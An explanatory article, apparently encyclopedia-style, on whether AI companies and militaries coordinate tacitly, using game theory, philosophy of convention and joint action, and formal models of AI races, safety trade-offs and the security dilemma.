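# Whether corporate and military AI development coordinate without explicit agreement

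## What it means to coordinate without an agreement

Since the mid-2010s, companies and armed forces, above all in the United States and China, have spent growing sums on artificial intelligence (AI), and advances on one side have given the other reasons to move faster. Four groups take part. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States or Alibaba and Moonshot in China, develop the most capable general models. Armed forces buy AI and adapt it for surveillance, targeting and drones. Governments fund the work, remove regulatory obstacles and try to keep the best hardware from their rivals. Investors pay for the data centres.

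In 2017 the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify people and objects in drone video. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. A year later OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and other partners announced Stargate, a venture that aims to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029. The US government has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China, whose policy of "military-civil fusion" draws private technology companies into military supply. Each step makes some of the others easier or more urgent, but no one has shown that the parties agreed on a common course. Some observers call this pattern coordination and others call it competition. They disagree partly about what causes the racing and partly about whether "coordinate" is the right word for it, so it helps to treat the two questions separately.

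### Racing as a game

In economics, a game is a situation in which each party's result depends on the choices of all the parties. A payoff is a number representing how much a party wants a given result. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The philosopher David Lewis observed in *Convention* (1969) that everyone in an equilibrium might have done better if several parties had acted differently at once.

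Take two developers, A and B, each of which can race or hold back. A's payoff comes first in each cell. If racing is a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a rival that holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Against a rival that races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. The story about prisoners that gave the game its name came later, from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the idea to psychologists. In this game, A does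 not need to guess what B will do, which matters for whether the two can be said to "coordinate."

In a trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, A does need to guess:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The order of preference differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each developer now prefers joint restraint to racing ahead alone. A developer might have this preference if one party's speed creates a risk of disaster for all of them. Both holding back and both racing are equilibria, because in either case neither developer gains by switching alone. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. A's expected payoff is then 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint has the higher expected payoff only if *p* exceeds two thirds.

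That threshold applies to one rival. If any one of four rivals can make restraint fail by racing, and the four choose independently, each must be a little over 90 per cent likely to hold back before A should do so. Lewis gives an extreme example of the same difficulty, in which a millionaire promises to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each first sends him $10. They would all profit if everyone paid, but Lewis says he would keep his $10 if he were one of them.

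Everyone racing is an equilibrium in both games, so an observer who sees only the racing cannot tell whether the parties would race whatever the others did or would stop if assured that the others would too.

### Meanings of "coordinate"

John Locke wrote of tacit agreement, in which people have not agreed to anything but the situation is as if they had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that it is hard to specify in which respects the situation resembles one with an actual agreement. More recent writers have mostly appealed to expectations instead of an imaginary agreement.

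In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980; first published 1960) reported informal experiments in which people tried to match one another's choices without communicating. Of 42 people who had to name heads or tails, 36 picked heads. Most of those who had to meet a stranger somewhere in New York went to Grand Central Station, and nearly all of them chose noon. Schelling called such a choice a focal point, an option so conspicuous that each person expects the other to expect it. He admitted that his sample was unscientific, but *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* still takes the idea as the starting point for research on how people divide things.

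People with opposed interests can also coordinate without an agreement, which Schelling called tacit bargaining. In one of his problems, two commanders each had to send troops to a line on a map, knowing that they would clash if their lines overlapped or left a gap. Fourteen of the 22 people who played one commander drew the line along the river, as did fourteen of those who played the other. The 15 who avoided the river produced 14 different lines. Schelling had limited war in mind, where enemies who cannot negotiate may still recognise the same stopping place. His examples show how rivals can stop somewhere, but the behaviour to explain in AI is that rivals keep going, so the examples fit less well than the frequent talk of "tacit coordination" might suggest.

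Building on Schelling's work, Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and wants everyone to follow as long as nearly everyone does. A different regularity must have been able to serve the same purpose, and all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Driving on the right is the usual example. Lewis also gives the example of contented oligopolists, who keep their prices within the range they expect from one another because a higher price loses customers and a lower one invites retaliation. His account is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One* (2026).

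Racing does not meet this definition. Lewis requires a coordination equilibrium, in which no party would be better off if any one party, itself or another, had acted differently. Drivers who keep right want other drivers to do the same, but a racer would prefer that its rival held back. If B alone did so, A's payoff would rise from 1 to 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and from 2 to 3 in the trust dilemma. Only mutual restraint in the trust dilemma is a coordination equilibrium, and even that is not a full convention, because the game has no second coordination equilibrium.

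Many philosophers find Lewis's account of convention too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Sugden's example of people who repeatedly dispute possession of some item and settle into a rule that whoever already holds it fights for it and the other gives way. The rule is stable, although each person would like the other to give way every time. Sugden also argues that "tit for tat", cooperating for as long as the other side does, could become a convention among people who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In a looser sense that keeps Lewis's expectations but drops his further conditions, parties coordinate tacitly when each picks its action because it expects the others to pick matching ones, without having agreed to. By this definition, two developers in a trust dilemma are coordinating if each races because it expects the other to race, even though both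 dislike the result. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, they are not coordinating, because each would race whatever it expected the other to do.

Philosophers who study joint action think it requires much more than matching expectations. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, imagines two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside. All three keep roughly the same pace and avoid collisions. Their choices may well be in an equilibrium that all three recognize, but the stranger is not walking with the other two because only the pair share an intention. Each of the pair intends that the two of them walk and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* explains, that their more detailed plans mesh.

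Margaret Gilbert argues that people need a joint commitment to act together, not just matching goals. *Walking Together* suggests that giving two people the same personal goal of walking side by side may bring them no closer together as far as they are concerned. According to Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, a joint commitment arises when the parties openly express their readiness for it. Each then has the standing to rebuke another who stops, and none can drop out without fault unless the others agree. Bratman accepts that such obligations are common but denies that they are essential, since two people can sing a duet after telling each other that neither has to continue.

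By either standard, rival laboratories that match one another's pace resemble the stranger on Fifth Avenue, because if one of them paused tomorrow, its competitors could hardly accuse it of breaking faith. A company that sells software to an air force has made an explicit agreement to deliver a product, but that falls well short of a commitment to keep a race going. On Gilbert's account, however, two people can be jointly committed to walking to the bank while each privately hopes not to get there. An executive's sincere wish to slow down therefore doesn't prove that the company has made no commitment to others.

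### From common response to conspiracy

Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, calls an explanation "invisible-hand" if it shows how a pattern that seems to need a designer arises from people who did not have it in mind. He describes two mechanisms. In an equilibrium process, each party adjusts to its surroundings, which changes the surroundings of its neighbours. In a filtering process, something removes whatever does not fit the pattern. Investors could act as a filter on AI companies. If money goes only to those that move fast, the survivors will all be fast, even if none of them looked at a competitor. The opposite kind of explanation, which Nozick calls "hidden-hand", traces apparently unconnected events to a deliberate design.

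Between these poles lie several possibilities, ordered below by how much each requires of the parties.

| Possibility | Source of the matching conduct | Observation that tells it from the next |
|---|---|---|
| Common response to the same conditions | Cheaper chips, new techniques or easy money reach everyone | A party keeps its pace when a rival alone speeds up or slows down |
| Reaction to a rival | A party speeds up because a rival has | The party would go on racing even if it were sure that the rival would hold back |
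| Tacit coordination on one of several equilibria | Each races because it expects the others to, and would hold back if it expected restraint | The match persists without any fresh public cue |
| Coordination by public signals | Each takes its cue from a statement or event that all can see | Nobody has accepted a commitment, and whoever departs from the pattern has broken no promise |
| Explicit agreement, made openly | The parties have communicated and accepted a commitment | The parties acknowledge the commitment and its terms |
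| Secret conspiracy | The parties have accepted a commitment and conceal it | Messages, testimony or payments that make sense only if there was a hidden agreement |

Parties may act alike because they are responding to the same event or because they are reacting to one another, and the difference is hard to observe. In an example of John Searle's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people scattered around a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, and each would have run even if alone. Similarly, a better chip or a new training method usually reaches several AI developers within months, so they speed up at about the same time whether or not they are reacting to one another. The useful evidence comes from events that affect only one party, such as a delay with purely internal causes.

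To distinguish a reaction from tacit coordination, we need to know what a party would do if it felt assured of the others' restraint, and parties rarely feel that assurance. Schelling describes a way to create it on a small scale. Parties that do not trust each other can divide a large undertaking into small consecutive steps, so that each can test the other's good faith with little at stake. If developers answered small steps of restraint with restraint, this would weaken the idea that they race whatever others do. It would not refute that idea, because tit for tat can sustain the same behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

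Public signals can coordinate people who have made no agreement. In another of Schelling's problems, one person has lost $16, another has found it, and they must write down matching claims or lose the money. A mediator suggests a $5 reward to each of them separately and leaves without waiting for a reply. All 15 participants wrote down the mediator's figure. Robert Aumann gave the idea a mathematical form, the correlated equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with two diners who want to meet but prefer different restaurants. Meeting is worth 2 to the one who gets his preferred place and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth nothing. Each can expect 1.5 if both follow the same coin toss, compared with two thirds in the only equilibrium where they randomise separately.

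AI developers might use a president's speech or a rival's launch date as a shared signal to coordinate. But such events also convey information. A company that announces an enormous data centre reveals something about its future strength, and its competitors may respond to that rather than to the signal. The clearest sign of coordination by signal would be a change of pace after an announcement that revealed nothing new about costs or capabilities.

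Competition lawyers know the problem of where signals end and agreement begins as tacit collusion. Gilbert's marks of joint commitment help somewhat to distinguish the two. Parties that have agreed tend to complain of breach, ask for consent before they leave, and make excuses when they fail, while parties that have merely read the same signal do none of this.

A conspiracy requires everything an agreement does, plus concealment. People who suspect one often point to social ties, such as executives who advise defence ministries or officers who join technology companies. Nozick shows why such ties prove little by sketching how a ruling class might form without anyone intending it. Wealthy parents choose similar schools for their children, the children marry one another, boards recruit people who resemble their members, and eventually these families set up organisations to deal with the government.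 The resulting group can act together and may well start to preserve itself on purpose. The start of a pattern and its continuation can therefore have different explanations, and evidence for one explanation is not evidence for the other.

Nozick raises another case that the table does not include. Someone may design an institution so that people who follow their own incentives produce a pattern that only the designer has in mind. For example, a government could arrange contracts and subsidies so that companies race. The government would then have designed the race, even though the companies had coordinated with nobody.

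### Four views of the AI race

Writers on the subject hold four main views. The first is that the race is rivalry without coordination, because each party gains by racing whatever the others do. The second is that each party races because it expects the others to, and would hold back if it could trust them. One form of this problem is known in international relations as the security dilemma. The third is that companies and militaries both profit from the race itself, through investment, contracts and budgets, so their aligned incentives keep it going without any plot. The fourth is that there is no AI arms race, and that the term is a misleading name for the commercial and military spread of a general technology.

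The first two views differ on whether a developer or a state would slow down if it were certain that the others would. The third differs from both on who gains. In either dilemma, all the racers would be better off if everyone stopped, but parties that depend on the race would not. The fourth is about whether one state's military build-up in AI is a response to another's or would have happened anyway. Answering these questions would not settle whether matching expectations count as coordination when no promise supports them. Lewis, Bratman and Gilbert would each say, for different reasons, that a race is not coordination, and the looser usage would apply the word only to the trust dilemma.

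## The view that racing is rivalry and involves no coordination

On the first of the four views, AI developers and armed forces keep pace with one another because each is going as fast as it can for its own reasons. A company that moves fast gains customers, staff and investment if its rivals slow down, and avoids losing them if they don't. A defence ministry that fears a surprise can reason in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. In that argument, two actors each choose whether to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work that people do. Racing is the dominant strategy, which means it gives each actor the best result whatever the other does.

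The view combines two claims. The first is that each party has its own reasons to race, so no agreement is needed to explain why they race. The second is that these reasons would hold whatever the party expected its rivals to do. Only the second claim rules out tacit coordination in the loose sense. The formal models of the AI race support the first claim much better than the second.

### Cutting safety to finish first

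*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later work starts from. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a winner that chose 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of a disaster for everyone. A team that takes more precautions therefore slows only itself, although every team benefits from the added safety.

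A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Safety can change a team's score by at most 1, so when μ is large, capability mostly determines who wins and a team gains little by skipping precautions.

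Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases it would have won anyway. The gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when *s* = μ/*en*. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/*en*, which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity. If μ/*en* is more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

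If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, and a close race is a dangerous one. The formulas for the three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
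| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Enmity and μ determine whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capabilities or everybody's. Adding teams usually increases the risk, with one exception. When teams know only their own capabilities and μ is 10, the risk at full enmity is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

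The teams in this model respond to one another without coordinating. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might arrive at the equilibrium by each cutting safety a little in response to the others' cuts. In the table's first case, a team's best reply to a rival that takes every precaution is a safety level of about 0.82, and its best reply to a rival that takes none is one third. A team therefore gives up some safety whatever it expects its rival to do, but gives up much more if it expects the rival to take no precautions. This is rivalry rather than tacit coordination because the only equilibrium is a safety level of one half each, so the teams could not reach a safer one by trusting each other.

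### A prize for one and a hazard for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster companies develop AI when they race than they would under a common rule, and why. In the model, three labs each devote 5 per cent of their computing power to safety research and choose how to split the rest between serving customers and research that makes models more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period" from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower lab has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. In the main scenario the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces risk.

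A lab's payoff is the probability that no catastrophe happens, multiplied by a discount for the time taken and by the value of what the lab can expect to own at the end. This value comes from its ordinary business and a chance at a commercial prize that only one lab wins. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but does not guarantee the prize, because customers can switch to a later model. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

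Two forces then push each lab to go faster than is best for the three together. The first is the contest, which rewards a lab for getting ahead even though someone wins the prize in any case and the labs gain nothing collectively from racing. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three, but a lab deciding whether to speed up considers only the loss of its own stake, a third of the total.

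Gan measures these forces by asking how large a reduction in hazard would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule the answer is *r*, the monthly discount rate, because the industry loses nothing by the delay except time. For *N* labs that choose separately, it is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where κ is how strongly a month's head start shifts the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own. To a single lab, a month saved is worth *r* in earlier income plus κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in better odds. The lab weighs this against only one *N*th of the hazard, and multiplying both sides by *N* gives the formula. With Gan's numbers, the racing labs demand a cut in hazard of about 8.3 per cent for a month's delay. Discounting accounts for 0.25 of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under the common rule, 0.25 would be enough.

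As a result, the racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule would reduce capability research to 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is close to a halt, stretching the period to 69 months and cutting the chance of catastrophe to about 6 per cent. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the period would last 30 months and the risk would be 47 per cent.

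The contest's share of the gap in risk depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first would slow the labs to 55 months and cut the risk to 12 per cent, which closes most of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first would cut the risk to 33 per cent, and the contest would account only for the rest of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times the relative weight to every private gain, including a better chance at the prize.

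| Assumed risk at full speed | Risk under a common rule | Contest's share of the gap, removed first | Contest's share, removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.8% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 3.8% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower risk level, the hazard externality explains the larger part of the danger on average. Gan therefore does not support the unqualified claim that competition for the market explains over nine tenths of it.

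The comparison of 18 months with 69 also needs some care, because the 18 months is an input. Gan takes it, the three companies, the 75 per cent risk and the 40 per cent risk under regulation from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, that computing power doubles every six months, that the discount rate is 3 per cent a year and that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then sets κ, the strength of the contest, to the value that makes the labs choose that share. The model therefore shows how decisive the contest would have to be to make labs race this fast, but it can't show that the contest is why they do. The 69 months is what a common rule would produce given all these assumptions.

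For some plausible inputs, no value of κ makes the labs settle at one half. This happens if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though the researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, which should make the risk higher.

In Gan's ideal case of open source, labs slow to the coordinated pace without any rule about speed. Every lab immediately publishes each finding about capabilities, so all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also moves the whole group towards both the danger and the reward, so each lab weighs the two as a common rule would. The result shows that rivals who share everything lose their private reason to hurry. It is weaker evidence about what publishing model weights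 would do, because real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much from speed as before. Even if the audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent, whereas a common rule with the same safety effort would reduce it to 4.1 per cent. This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that each lab chooses one research share and keeps to it. The labs cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste, so regular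 contact between them cannot affect their pace.

Gan's labs respond to one another, like the teams in the older model. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. After a small cut by one lab, the others slow a little if the prize is more than three times the value of a lab's ordinary business, and speed up if it is less. They do not change pace if it is exactly three times, as in Gan's baseline. The labs keep racing in all these cases, and a pledge by all three to keep to the coordinated pace would fail because each would gain by breaking it. These results fit the rivalry view, although Gan's numerical checks do not prove that the racing equilibrium is the only one.

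### More rivals

If rivalry alone drives the race, the number of rivals should matter. In Gan's main scenario, labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four. The rise is this steep partly because of how Gan spreads the hazard across labs. If each new lab instead brings its own full hazard, research per lab can fall as labs join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan computed.

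Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. They also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI when the number of firms is below a critical threshold, but that above it firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold.

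Dziuda argues in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms race for something worth less than nothing because other firms are racing. On this view, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain how executives can warn of disaster, ask for regulation and spend billions on the technology all at once, without any hidden understanding among them. Although the firms are rivals in this account, whether and how hard each one races depends on what it expects the others to do. The article also reports that if a firm could convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well.

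The effect of the number of competitors is less settled than these papers suggest. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium, and all players end up at the same level, even if they value the prize differently. An observer could easily mistake this uniformity for coordination.

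### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Racing at a fixed pace is not a dominant strategy in any of the models so far. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out when it would be. In their study for RAND, an American research organisation, two countries each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same programme, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

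Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter. The first country's expected payoffs are then as follows, for a small and a large shared cost:

| First country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, *c* = 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Accelerate, *c* = 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Baseline, *c* = 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Accelerate, *c* = 3 | 5 | 3 |

When *c* is 1, accelerating is better in both columns, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, each country does best by matching the other, as in a trust dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 here. This product is the extra chance of being first that a country gains by accelerating alone, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. Abraham and colleagues have shown that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma if this product exceeds the shared cost.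 They have not shown that it is one in general, despite the title of their report.

In both versions, a country should accelerate if its rival does. This result assumes that a second racer adds no risk beyond what the first has created. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption could change the game. For example, with a shared cost of 3, holding back would become the better reply to a racing rival if the second racer added a cost of more than 2.

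Racing may also stop being the dominant strategy when the countries choose repeatedly rather than once. In the repeated version of the RAND model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and the countries benefit from ordinary progress in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. This threat can sustain restraint, even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and both countries benefit more in the meantime from holding back together than from racing together. A country that held back because of the threat, or raced because it thought the threat had failed, would be acting on an expectation about its rival.

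Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers what looks like a way round the RAND condition. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, which will be worth *V* if it is safe. Deployment costs *I*, the probability that the system is safe is π (no relation to Gan's), and an unsafe system costs each player *D*. In the simplest case, in which the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

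leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. If *I* is 10, π is one half and *D* is 100, a player prefers to lead once AGI is worth more than 20, although deploying has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises its upper end to 220 and leaves the lower end at 20, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without making players less willing to lead.

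The race gets worse when a player believes its own system is safer. If it thinks its system is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, deploying first appears to save a tenth of *D*. That is 10 in this example, enough to cover the whole investment. Tan cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having justified their speed in roughly this way.

The cancellation is correct algebra, but it compares leading only with following. It assumes that if a player waits, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If waiting might instead mean that nobody deploys for the time being, the loss from disaster appears on only one side of the comparison and no longer cancels. Tan makes a similar point about monitoring. A leader that could be sure its rival was unable to deploy for a long time would stop hurrying and prioritize safety, even inside the suicide region.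 Tan also says the model differs from RAND's in starting with the race already under way and taking the opponent's acceleration as the default. Its players race because they expect their opponent to race, not regardless of what they expect.

### What would have to be measured

If racing is strictly dominant, it is sound to infer that the racers are not coordinating. But whether it is dominant depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured, and this is why similar models disagree about the game. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that when the risk is low, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, and when the risk is high, it stops only if its rival stops. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the answer also depends on the probability of doom. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes an opponent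 more likely to race.

A company might value arriving first at $800 billion more than arriving second, and racing alone might raise its chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Under the RAND condition, racing is then dominant as long as the company puts the expected cost of the added risk below $200 billion. If the company is worth $2 trillion and counts only its own destruction as a loss, it would race whatever its rival did, up to an added risk of 10 per cent. If it also cared about what happened to everyone else, racing would stop being dominant at a far smaller risk.

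Ordinary business data contain evidence about some of these quantities. The value of being first depends on how long a lead lasts and on whether customers stay with the leader once a rival has caught up. How much a company improves its chances by racing depends partly on how quickly others can copy its work. These two quantities would need to be estimated separately, since the observed pace of research alone cannot be used to distinguish a large prize from a contest in which a small lead counts for a lot. In Gan's model, the pace determines only the product of the two quantities.

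The risk is much harder to estimate. The choice depends on how much one more fast developer adds to the danger when others are already going fast, and there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate this from. It also depends on what the decision-makers believe about the risk and how much they mind a rival's success, and they may have reasons to misstate either. Their conduct may be better evidence than their estimates. If they kept racing after a rival slowed down, that would suggest they race unconditionally, but only if the slowdown were large enough to remove their fear of coming second.

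## The view that racing depends on what each side expects

On the second of the four views, companies and governments race because they expect one another to. They would rather slow down together than try to win a fast race, which could end in disaster for all of them. If they all expected one another to hold back, none would gain by racing. On this view, when they all race, they are tacitly coordinating, in the loose sense, on the outcome they like less.

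On this account, parties can race even if none of them is aggressive or underestimates the danger. The account does assume that every party prefers joint restraint to racing ahead alone, and most of the dispute is about whether they do.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the underlying problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). A group that lives alongside others with no authority above them has to worry about attack, so it acquires power to protect itself. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group new reason to worry. In Herz's account, the cycle can start without anyone wanting conquest.

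*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) connects this problem to the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if he thinks the others will. He may worry that another hunter doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a rabbit or distrusts someone else. If he voices that worry, the others have more reason to expect him to leave.

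States also face the difficulty that many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Jervis thinks British leaders were right to see the German fleet as a weapon against Britain, but they often overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany.

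Leaders who assume that everyone knows their intentions are peaceful will take a rival's alarm as proof of aggression. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning an attack. On that reasoning, the Soviet Union would arm in response only if it had aggressive plans. A government that restricts chip exports to protect its lead in AI could misread a rival's crash programme in the same way.

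Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off, and if both did, both would have wasted a good deal of money. The memorandum therefore favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build. Anyone who leaves out joint restraint will conclude that racing is best in a trust dilemma as well as in a prisoner's dilemma.

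How strongly fear drives a race depends partly on how much a party would lose by wrongly trusting its rival. A party that could survive its rival's head start can wait and see what the rival does. Jervis's example is the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected a catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Jervis adds that inspections can make restraint easier when each side is ready to hold back if the other does.

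Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, is less hopeful. He argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably leads them to compete. If he is right, restraint may still be an equilibrium in theory, but great powers will rarely trust each other enough to reach it.

### How much trust restraint requires

The two-thirds threshold in the earlier trust dilemma comes from its four payoffs: 4 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for joint racing and 0 for holding back against a racer. If the rival races, a party that held back loses 2 compared with racing. If the rival holds back, a party that also held back gains 1 compared with racing alone. In general, restraint pays when

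*p* > loss from misplaced trust / (loss from misplaced trust + gain from justified trust)

which here is 2/(2 + 1). If a party could survive a rival's head start well enough for the 0 to become a 1, the threshold would fall to one half. If racing alone paid 3.5, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Once racing alone pays more than 4, no amount of trust is enough and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

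When the threshold is above one half, a party that has no idea what its rival will do, and so considers both choices equally likely, will race. Two such parties would both race although neither expected the other to. This would not be tacit coordination even in the loose sense, because they would be racing because of uncertainty, not matching expectations. It could become tacit coordination later if each saw the other racing and came to expect more of it.

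### Superintelligence and the fear of winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. People who favour racing assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman start from these premises and try to show that a government that accepts them should be afraid to race.

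A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival that expected it would have reason to attack the data centres or chip factories first. The rival might not attack if it did not know what superintelligence could do or how far the project had advanced, or if it thought it could win the race itself. But a rival unaware of what superintelligence could do would give no reason to race, and a project of this size would be hard to hide. A rival with a good chance of winning would make the race so close that nobody had time for safety. Spying does not help, because a rival that can steal the research keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

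Winning would also be dangerous. Other states could match a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage would probably have to come from a sudden leap, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and army, so an American victory could end American democracy. This last danger may not deter the leaders who would hold that power, so the argument is weaker the more say they have in the decision.

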